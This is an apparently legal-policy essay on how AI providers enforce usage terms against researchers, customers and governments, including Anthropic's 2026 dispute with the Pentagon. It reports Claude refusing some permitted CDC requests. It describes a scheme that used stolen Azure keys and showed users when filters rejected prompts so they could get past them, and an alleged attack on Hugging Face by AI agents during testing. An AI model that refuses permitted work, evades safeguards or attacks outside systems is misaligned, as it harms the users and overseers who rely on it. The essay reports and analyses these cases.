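Independent researchers often have to behave like attackers. To find out whether a model will help with fraud, they must ask it for fraudulent material, and to test it for bias in hiring, they must submit thousands of invented résumés. The hiring test could violate several of Anthropic's rules, which forbid falsified employment records, automated account creation and the use of multiple accounts to evade detection. A researcher with no harmful purpose might therefore lose access halfway through the study.

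Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers offer researchers two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would add a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that companies didn't choose who examined their systems. The open letter that Klyman mentions supported the idea.

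Protecting researchers from account closure may matter more than protecting them from lawsuits, since a company can close an account easily, while a lawsuit is slow and attracts publicity. The US Copyright Office came to a related conclusion in October 2024, when it recommended against exempting AI safety research from the law on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, which an exemption wouldn't change.

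Providers have mostly responded by giving selected people permission. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for verified security testers and life scientists, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paid vetted researchers to find ways around their protections. These schemes produce useful findings but concentrate on dangers the companies already worry about. For example, a sociologist who suspects that Claude gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps doesn't obviously qualify for any of them.

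Companies can reasonably object that criminals would pose as researchers. According to Anthropic, one of the ShinyHunters hackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the hacker had also broken into and extorted. A safe harbour for anyone who claims good intentions would therefore be easy to abuse. The risk is much smaller for a registered study that uses invented data and touches no outside systems, such as the test with paired résumés. A provider could protect such studies in advance and still require individual approval for work on malware or viruses.

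## What courts do with the terms

A provider that catches a customer breaking its rules can close the account and also sue for breach of contract. To win, it has to prove that the customer agreed to a contract, that the rule is clear and fair enough to enforce, and that the breach caused a loss, which is the hardest part with most safety rules. It also needs a remedy that a court can order.

### What a provider would have to prove

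Suppose Anthropic claimed damages from the recruiting firm because employers had rejected applicants without anyone reviewing the rankings. The contract itself would be easy to prove. US courts usually enforce online terms if the customer had reasonable notice of them and clearly agreed, and an engineer who clicks a button to accept them satisfies both tests. Courts are more doubtful about terms that customers supposedly accept just by using a service or product. In 2002 a US appeals court refused to hold people to the licence for some free Netscape software, because the link to the licence was further down the page than the download button.

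The rule must also be clear enough for a judge or arbitrator to apply. If recruiters never opened the rejected files, they plainly didn't "meaningfully review" them. If they spent 20 seconds on each file, the firm could argue that Anthropic never set a minimum. Microsoft would find it even harder to prove that a monthly audit was not "appropriate" oversight.

The firm might then argue that the terms are too unfair to enforce, which US courts call unconscionable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI explains that Florida courts require both that one side lacked a meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favour the other. California also requires both, but lets strong evidence of one make up for weaker evidence of the other. The firm could not negotiate Anthropic's terms, which helps it show that it lacked a meaningful choice. But a duty to look at rankings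 before rejecting people is hardly oppressive, and courts generally expect businesses to protect their own interests.

Even if Anthropic proved all this, it would probably recover almost nothing. Contract damages are meant to put the winner in the position it would have been in had the other side kept its promise. If the firm had reviewed every ranking, Anthropic would have received the same $60,000. Anthropic can't claim the rejected applicants' losses as its own. It might claim for damage to its reputation, but it would struggle to put a figure on that.

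A contract can specify in advance the sum owed for a breach, for example $100 for each unreviewed rejection. US courts strike out such a clause if the sum is a penalty instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss, and here the provider's loss is close to zero. English courts are more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free even though it had lost nothing directly. On that reasoning, an English court might uphold a moderate charge for skipping the review. OpenAI's 2025 agreement contains no such charge.

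Courts can also issue an injunction, an order to stop doing something, when money would not be an adequate remedy. Injunctions suit public harms better than damages do, but a provider seldom needs one against its own customer because it can cut off access within minutes. A lawsuit might cost the provider several times the customer's annual fee. It would also give the customer's lawyers access to the provider's internal documents, and a court could publicly rule that the term was too vague. Providers therefore have good reason to suspend customers rather than sue them.

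### Disputes that outsiders never see

The recruiting firm might want to sue if a provider suspended it by mistake. OpenAI's 2025 agreement sends most such disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. Suppose OpenAI wrongly suspends the firm on 1 March. The firm fills out a form that day and tries to settle, but it can't start arbitration until 30 April, 60 days later. It must then pay the filing fees. A single arbitrator hears the case through written submissions, by phone or video, or in person in San Francisco.

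OpenAI's agreement makes an exception to arbitration that lets either side go straight to court for an order "to stop unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". This helps OpenAI more than a suspended customer, who wants access restored. California law allows a court to grant temporary relief if an arbitrator's decision would otherwise come too late to matter, but the customer would have to pay for that case too.

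Customers can't combine their claims in a class action. If 500 firms lost access because of the same faulty classifier and hired the same lawyers, the arbitration body would divide them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one hearing. This saves fees, but the ten arbitrators could reach different conclusions about the same classifier.

Arbitration hearings are private, and the decisions are usually unpublished. This may suit a firm that doesn't want its clients to learn about a suspension, and arbitration is often cheaper than court. But if an arbitrator decided how much human review a hiring tool needs, other recruiting firms would never hear about it. Court rulings could gradually settle what words like "appropriate" mean, which private awards can't do.

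An arbitration clause generally binds only people who agreed to it. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, Microsoft failed in September 2026 to make ChatGPT users arbitrate their claim that it had made OpenAI rely on its cloud, although the judge dismissed the antitrust claim itself. State attorneys general have not agreed to any provider's terms, so their cases proceed in open court.

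### Changed terms and unfair terms

US courts often uphold a clause that lets one party change the contract, but they limit how that party may do so. In 2007 an appeals court ruled that a telephone company could not bind a customer by posting new terms on its website without telling him, because customers don't have to keep checking for changes. Other courts have refused to enforce arbitration clauses that a company could rewrite at any time, even for disputes already under way. They reasoned that a company hasn't committed to arbitrate if it can withdraw its promise whenever it likes.

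OpenAI seems to have drafted its 2025 agreement with such rulings in mind. The agreement requires OpenAI to give notice of material changes and doesn't apply updates to disputes that arose earlier. If OpenAI emailed the recruiting firm a new rule a month in advance and the firm kept using the service, a court would probably enforce the rule. The firm could more easily challenge a change that OpenAI considered minor and only posted, if the change turned out to matter.

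European law examines standard terms more closely, but much of the protection is for consumers.

| Law | Can a business customer use it? | Changes made by one side |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, but businesses seldom succeed | Usually valid for the future, with notice |
| EU unfair terms directive | No, consumers only | Suspect unless the contract states a valid reason |
| Germany | Yes | Must be reasonable for the other side |
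| UK | Yes, mainly against limits on liability | Must be reasonable if they allow a substantially different service |

A German recruiting firm that uses OpenAI's services probably could not rely on the German rule, because OpenAI's agreement applies Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A contract between a German customer and OpenAI's Irish company is international enough for that choice of law to count. A British firm might also be unable to rely on the UK's rules, unless a court found that OpenAI had chosen Irish law mainly to avoid them.

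None of these laws would help a job applicant much. Their test is whether a term is unfair to the customer, and the customer benefits when a provider drops the customer's duty to review rankings.

### Microsoft's case against people with stolen keys

In the best-documented lawsuit by a provider over misuse of its models, Microsoft sued people who were not its customers. In late July 2024, it noticed that someone was using customers' access keys to create prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service. Thieves had taken the keys from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

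Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the scheme used a program called de3u, which gave users a simple page for describing the image they wanted. A relay server then sent the request to Azure with a stolen key, so that it looked like a customer's. The program was also meant to stop Azure from rewriting dangerous prompts, and it showed users when a filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them learn how to get past the filter. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

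Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The following February it named four developers, who lived in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). The complaint discusses Microsoft's customer agreement and code of conduct over several pages but doesn't claim breach of contract, probably because the thieves used the service under the names of customers who had accepted the terms and were themselves victims.

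Microsoft based its claims on US laws against hacking, bypassing digital locks, misusing trademarks and racketeering, along with Virginia's rules on trespass and interference with contracts. It used its terms only as background, to help show who had permission to use the service and which images it prohibited. Three of the users Microsoft sued apparently made no images that violated its content rules, but using a stolen key was enough for Microsoft to sue them.

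These laws also avoid the problem of proving a loss. Under the law on digital locks, Microsoft could ask for $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. It alleged at least 2,500 acts, for a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million. This claim depends on Microsoft's argument that copyright protects its access and filtering software as a creative work.

The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, as Neowin's *Microsoft cracks down on global cybercrime network, Storm-2139, exploiting generative AI* reports. Microsoft could cancel a stolen key, but the group could steal another. Unlike suspension, a court order can help Microsoft take down websites and identify the people behind them, although the company may never collect money from developers in Iran or Vietnam.

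The same approach wouldn't work against the recruiting firm. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the hacking law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. A firm that has a valid key but skips the human review is in a similar position. Microsoft's case is therefore weak evidence of whether courts would enforce a safety duty against an ordinary customer.

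### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Providers also use their terms to defend themselves. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In November, according to PC Gamer, OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its rules, citing usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also cited its ban on bypassing safeguards and its requirement that minors have a parent's consent.

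The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

These were consumer terms, but a provider could make the same argument about a business customer's product. The argument is weak under contract law, at least when the user is a minor, because California lets minors cancel most contracts and lets their heirs do so if they die.

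The argument is stronger as a claim about who caused the harm. A manufacturer generally isn't liable for misuse it could not have foreseen, and a court can reduce damages if the victim was partly at fault. OpenAI could also argue that its rules and safeguards show reasonable care, and that no company can stop every determined user. It has said that the parents' complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively.

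OpenAI's written rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is good evidence that it foresaw this use. A company that foresees a danger may need to do more than forbid it in its terms of service, especially when its own software is taking part in the conversation. Few users read those terms, and people in a crisis are unlikely to consult them.

No court appears to have ruled on this defence yet. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with 12 others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In August the court was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for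 ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), and the litigation could last for years.

### When a state treats a safety claim as a broken promise

In 2026 several US states began using OpenAI's own statements about safety against it.

| State | Filed in 2026 | Main complaint about OpenAI's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | It called ChatGPT safe and adequately tested when it was not |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | October | It made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents |
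| Texas | October | Its safety marketing was deceptive |
| California | November | It misled the public about how it controlled its tests |

The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite safeguards that users could easily get around, age ratings for the app, and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026) describes the Texas suit, which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

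Under Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The state doesn't have to show that any user read a particular page and relied on it. One of the state's more specific allegations is that OpenAI compressed months of GPT-4o testing into one week to launch before Google, even though its published safety framework required extensive evaluation. If Florida can prove this, it can compare OpenAI's stated procedure with what the company did.

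An acceptable use policy is harder to use this way, because most of it restricts what customers may do. A rule against stalking people with the model doesn't commit the provider to catching everyone who does. Anthropic says only that it "may" suspend violators. The Florida Attorney General mentions OpenAI's terms of use mainly to argue that they are unfair to consumers, who must accept them without a reasonable chance to understand how the product works.

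Two rulings by the same US appeals court suggest that courts may treat a specific safety promise differently from a general description of a service. The messaging app Yolo had told users that it would identify and ban anyone who sent harassing messages, but allegedly ignored complaints. In 2024 the court let a misrepresentation claim against it proceed. In 2025 the court rejected a similar claim against the dating app Grindr, which had said only that it was designed to create a safe and secure environment. Both rulings concerned a law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, and that law may not protect a company whose own model writes the text. But the distinction would matter in a deception case too.

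An unenforced safety rule is probably not a misleading promise by itself. It could become one if the provider tells the public that it monitors for violations and removes violators, then makes little effort to do so. The closest precedent is in privacy law, where the US Federal Trade Commission has treated a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception since the late 1990s. A privacy policy is easier to compare with what the company did because it mainly describes the company's own conduct.

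California's case also concerns OpenAI's own conduct. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to the state, OpenAI broke its internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state is therefore policing how a developer tests its models, which customer contracts barely mention.

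States can also seek far more than a contract claim would yield. Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted every misled user as a separate violation, the maximum for 100,000 users would be $1 billion. Courts could order much less, but the threat is still more serious than a contract claim for a loss of almost zero.

This liability might make providers less open. Their lawyers could advise them to replace every "will" with "may" and delete any commitment that someone could check. Outsiders would then lose detailed policies that they learn a lot from. But providers also use safety claims to attract customers, and a company that profits from such a claim should expect a state to check it. A sensible ruling would penalise false statements about what the provider does and leave it free to publish rules that it can't enforce perfectly.

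### The applicant who can't sue on the contract

A rejected applicant has a stronger personal interest in the review duty than the recruiting firm or Anthropic. Yet the applicant usually can't enforce it, even if the contract, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't expressly exclude outsiders. In California, an outsider must show that they would benefit from the contract, that the parties had a motivating purpose to provide that benefit, and that letting the outsider sue fits the contract's aims and the parties' expectations.

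The California Supreme Court applied this test in 2019 to a worker who sued her employer's payroll company, claiming that it had miscalculated her wages. She lost because her employer had hired the company to make the employer's own work easier. The recruiting firm likewise buys access to a model to build a product. The applicant could reply that Anthropic wrote the review duty specifically to protect people like them, which is a better argument than the worker had. English law gives outsiders somewhat stronger rights, but it lets the contracting parties exclude those rights.

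The applicant would also have to sue the firm rather than Anthropic, because the firm agreed to have someone review the rankings and Anthropic never promised to check. In 2009 a US appeals court rejected a similar claim by workers at Walmart's foreign suppliers, who said the company had failed to enforce its code of conduct. The court found that the code gave Walmart a right to inspect factories but created no duty to the workers to do so.

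Injured third parties therefore rely on negligence and product liability law. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates are suing OpenAI, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The Daily Journal reported that a federal judge refused to halt the son's estate's case, noting that a failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ for self-harm and harm to others. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A usage policy that bans violence might help prove that OpenAI knew of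 the general danger, but it wouldn't create a duty to warn a particular victim.

There is a good case for letting outsiders enforce at least some of the terms. The applicant bears the loss and so has a reason to find out what happened, whereas the provider has little reason to sue. The main objection is cost. If 480 rejected applicants could each claim $1,000 because nobody read their files, the firm would owe $480,000, eight times its annual fee. It would probably switch to a provider without a review duty or to an open-weight model. Providers would anticipate this and write weaker rules.

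A narrower right would avoid most of this. The contract could let any applicant demand the review that should have taken place, but not compensation. Even if all 480 asked, the work would be no more than the firm should already have arranged. Applicants would still need to learn that AI had ranked them, so the right would depend on the duty to tell them.

An organisation could also enforce the duty on applicants' behalf. After a factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a safety agreement that let unions take them to arbitration. Unions brought two cases, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million. Civil rights groups or unions could bring similar cases over hiring tools. But the brands signed under intense public pressure, and a provider that offered such a right when its competitors did not would risk losing customers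 to them.

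## When the customer is a government

A government can demand different terms from a provider, and if the provider refuses, the government has legal powers that no other customer has. A recruiting firm that dislikes Anthropic's terms can only buy a model somewhere else.

Under its usage policy, Anthropic may agree with "certain governmental customers" to tailor its restrictions to their public mission and legal authorities, so an army could get permission for weapons work that the drone start-up is not allowed to do. Anthropic does so only if it judges the agreed restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harm, so the final decision is the company's. In 2026 the US military rejected that arrangement.

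### The Pentagon's contract

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was already supplying national security customers with special models called Claude Gov. By January 2026 its usage policy for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

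Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see how the military used Claude. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The bans therefore failed the detection condition from the start and depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. Pentagon officials don't seem to have considered the bans a security problem at first, since they gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans were in force.

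In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "any lawful use" clause, under which the provider sets no limits on a government customer's use beyond those in law. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to include the clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not the two bans.

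Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it wasn't reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can buy location data from brokers that they would generally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Analysts could study only a small part of such data, but a model could use it to build files on millions of people. A promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent this or rule out autonomous weapons, which no US law bans. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can change that policy.

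Pentagon officials worried about depending on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled that Anthropic offered exceptions to its bans at a meeting in December 2025, but the military would have had to call the company in real time to get one. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software.

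### Three days to accept

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of its models. Providers usually set such deadlines for their customers. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, gives them 30 days for a material change.

Hegseth threatened that the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei, who had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, refused the demand on 26 February.

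The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, accusing the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". About an hour later Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could not do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon told its components to remove the company's products within 180 days.

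More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. The company estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they remained in force. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most that the Pentagon contract could have brought in each year. The customer had the heavier sanction here, whereas the provider has it in an ordinary contract such as the recruiting firm's, because losing the model could halt the firm's whole product.

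### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | San Francisco court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Designation under a 2010 law, Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors | Designation under a 2018 law |
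| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether a hearing afterwards was enough | No | Yes |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found little evidence of a security risk. The Pentagon based its whole case on a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government didn't dispute this, and also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

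That left the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. In his memo, Michael attributed the loss of trust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. Other evidence suggested that officials did not really fear sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports.

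Lin also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in the 2010 law, which Congress passed because it was concerned about attacks on military systems. Nothing in that law allows the Pentagon to bar a company from civilian agencies or to forbid contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided that a supplier poses a covered risk if it could "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and so "deny" the customer its use. He accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic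 does it".

Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones. Anthropic can't change a version the military has already installed, but its training largely determines what the next one will refuse to do. Lin considered it important that the military tests every version before using it. The D.C. Circuit judges were less confident about how much anyone can learn about a model in advance. At the May hearing, Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

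The majority had some evidence for its concern. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

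But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so this risk doesn't distinguish Anthropic from the companies that replaced it. Refusals are also separate from Anthropic's contractual bans, since a ban can't make a model stop working and a model can refuse a task that the contract allows. If the Pentagon feared refusals, it could have tested for them or required Anthropic to remove them from Claude Gov. The majority did not think Hegseth had to pursue such alternatives. It held that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by the military's main contractors.

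### Speech or a contract term

Both courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but they disagreed about whether it caused the Pentagon to exclude the company. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon did so because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because it supported AI regulation. A customer can normally stop buying from a company that rejects its terms, even if the company has also criticised the customer.

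The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was also reviewing measures that went far beyond the Pentagon's own systems. A dispute over military contracts doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor couldn't use it for payroll. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion, but the government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If that was the real concern, accepting the "any lawful use" clause would not have removed it.

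The 2018 law normally requires the Pentagon to give a company notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The Pentagon skipped this step, claiming urgency. It sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's reply, and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. The majority held that this later exchange made any earlier error harmless. The error might still harm a company that loses billions of dollars of business in the meantime, although Lin had blocked the broadest measures since 26 March.

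Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean something intentionally subversive and deceptive, because the law lists it beside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had openly written its restrictions into a contract, and Henderson thought Congress didn't intend the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated different threats.

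Henderson's reading also seems better because providers commonly reserve the right to suspend access, as OpenAI does in its agreement for federal agencies. A suspension denies the customer the product's function, so under the majority's reading an ordinary suspension clause might itself support a finding of supply chain risk. The Secretary would still have to find a threat to national security and conclude that milder measures weren't reasonably available. But if judges review those findings as deferentially as they did here, these requirements may not protect a provider very well.

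On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling, and the two sides do not appear to have settled. For now, the military and its contractors can't use Claude in the Pentagon's systems, but civilian agencies can.

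### What other providers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published parts of the text. Google's and xAI's terms are known mainly from press reports.

| Provider | Uses the Pentagon may make | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (offer rejected) | Most military and intelligence work | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
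| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and human control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires it |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Reportedly a statement that some uses are not intended, without a veto |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported |

OpenAI's first version tied its limits closely to existing law. Within days, after public criticism, the company announced that the Pentagon had agreed not to use its models deliberately to track or monitor Americans, including with data bought from brokers. This restriction is close to one of the two bans for which the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic. Because it covers only deliberate tracking or monitoring, an agency might still collect information on Americans while investigating foreigners.

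OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it applies only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control. OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes these standards as they stood at signing, so a later policy change wouldn't loosen them. It also says it runs its models only in the cloud, controls their technical safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved. If so, OpenAI has more practical influence over how the military uses its models than Anthropic had. The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a written rule limiting lawful operations than to a supplier's technical control.

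In April 2026 The Information reported that Google's contract for classified work describes its models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, so if an officer used Gemini to choose targets without adequate oversight, Google could point to the statement but might have no remedy. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified systems in February, before Anthropic's deadline, according to press reports.

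Civilian agencies' contracts may come to include a similar clause. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, proposed standard terms for AI contracts. The draft would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and would require that the system not refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

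Such a clause could leave the recruiting firm with conflicting obligations. Suppose it builds its tool on Claude and sells it to a federal agency that wants to reject applicants automatically. If the law allowed this, the draft clause would require the firm to permit it, but Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review each ranking. The firm would have to make a special arrangement with Anthropic or switch to a model with looser terms.

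### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A 2025 case suggests that a foreign government has less power over a US company. On 6 August, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system collected calls across Gaza and the West Bank, and staff on the project reportedly used the slogan "a million calls an hour".

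Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After earlier reports, the company reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's August article, it hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the article and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

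The investigators did not read the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised to protect customers' content. They relied on the company's own business records, such as contracts, emails and accounts, which showed how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands and which AI services it bought. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Without the journalists and their sources, Microsoft might never have discovered the breach, even though the unit kept the recordings in Microsoft's data centres.

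Microsoft could penalize the unit, but with limited effect. The unit reportedly moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft cut it off. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Microsoft also kept providing the Israeli military with other services, including cybersecurity. The withdrawal made the project harder and more expensive but probably didn't end it. It may still have deterred other customers, who now know that Microsoft will sometimes cut off part of a government.

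Israel's government could not practically punish Microsoft the way the US government punished Anthropic. It couldn't close off the company's largest market, and much of its own administration depended on Microsoft's software. A provider's terms are therefore more likely to restrain a government that needs the provider and has little legal power over it. The Pentagon had far more power over Anthropic and needed it less, because several rivals were ready to take its place.

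A foreign government can still protect itself when it negotiates the contract. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus, bars the companies from suspending Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of service. If the report is accurate, neither company could do under that contract what Microsoft did, and the public could not learn of the restriction from the companies' published policies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public only because the two sides failed to agree.

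### Who should decide

The Pentagon has a serious argument about democracy, which Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes in a statement from the think tank, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president and Congress can investigate a war, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. The company can also rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes, and a future management might have worse judgement than the present one. A different provider could refuse to let its model help defend an ally, and many supporters of Anthropic's bans would object to that.

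The military also has practical reasons to want full control. A missile manufacturer doesn't approve each target, and a commander can't pause an operation to ask a software company what a word in its policy means. Anthropic's offer to grant exceptions by phone, if Michael described it correctly, would have been a poor solution.

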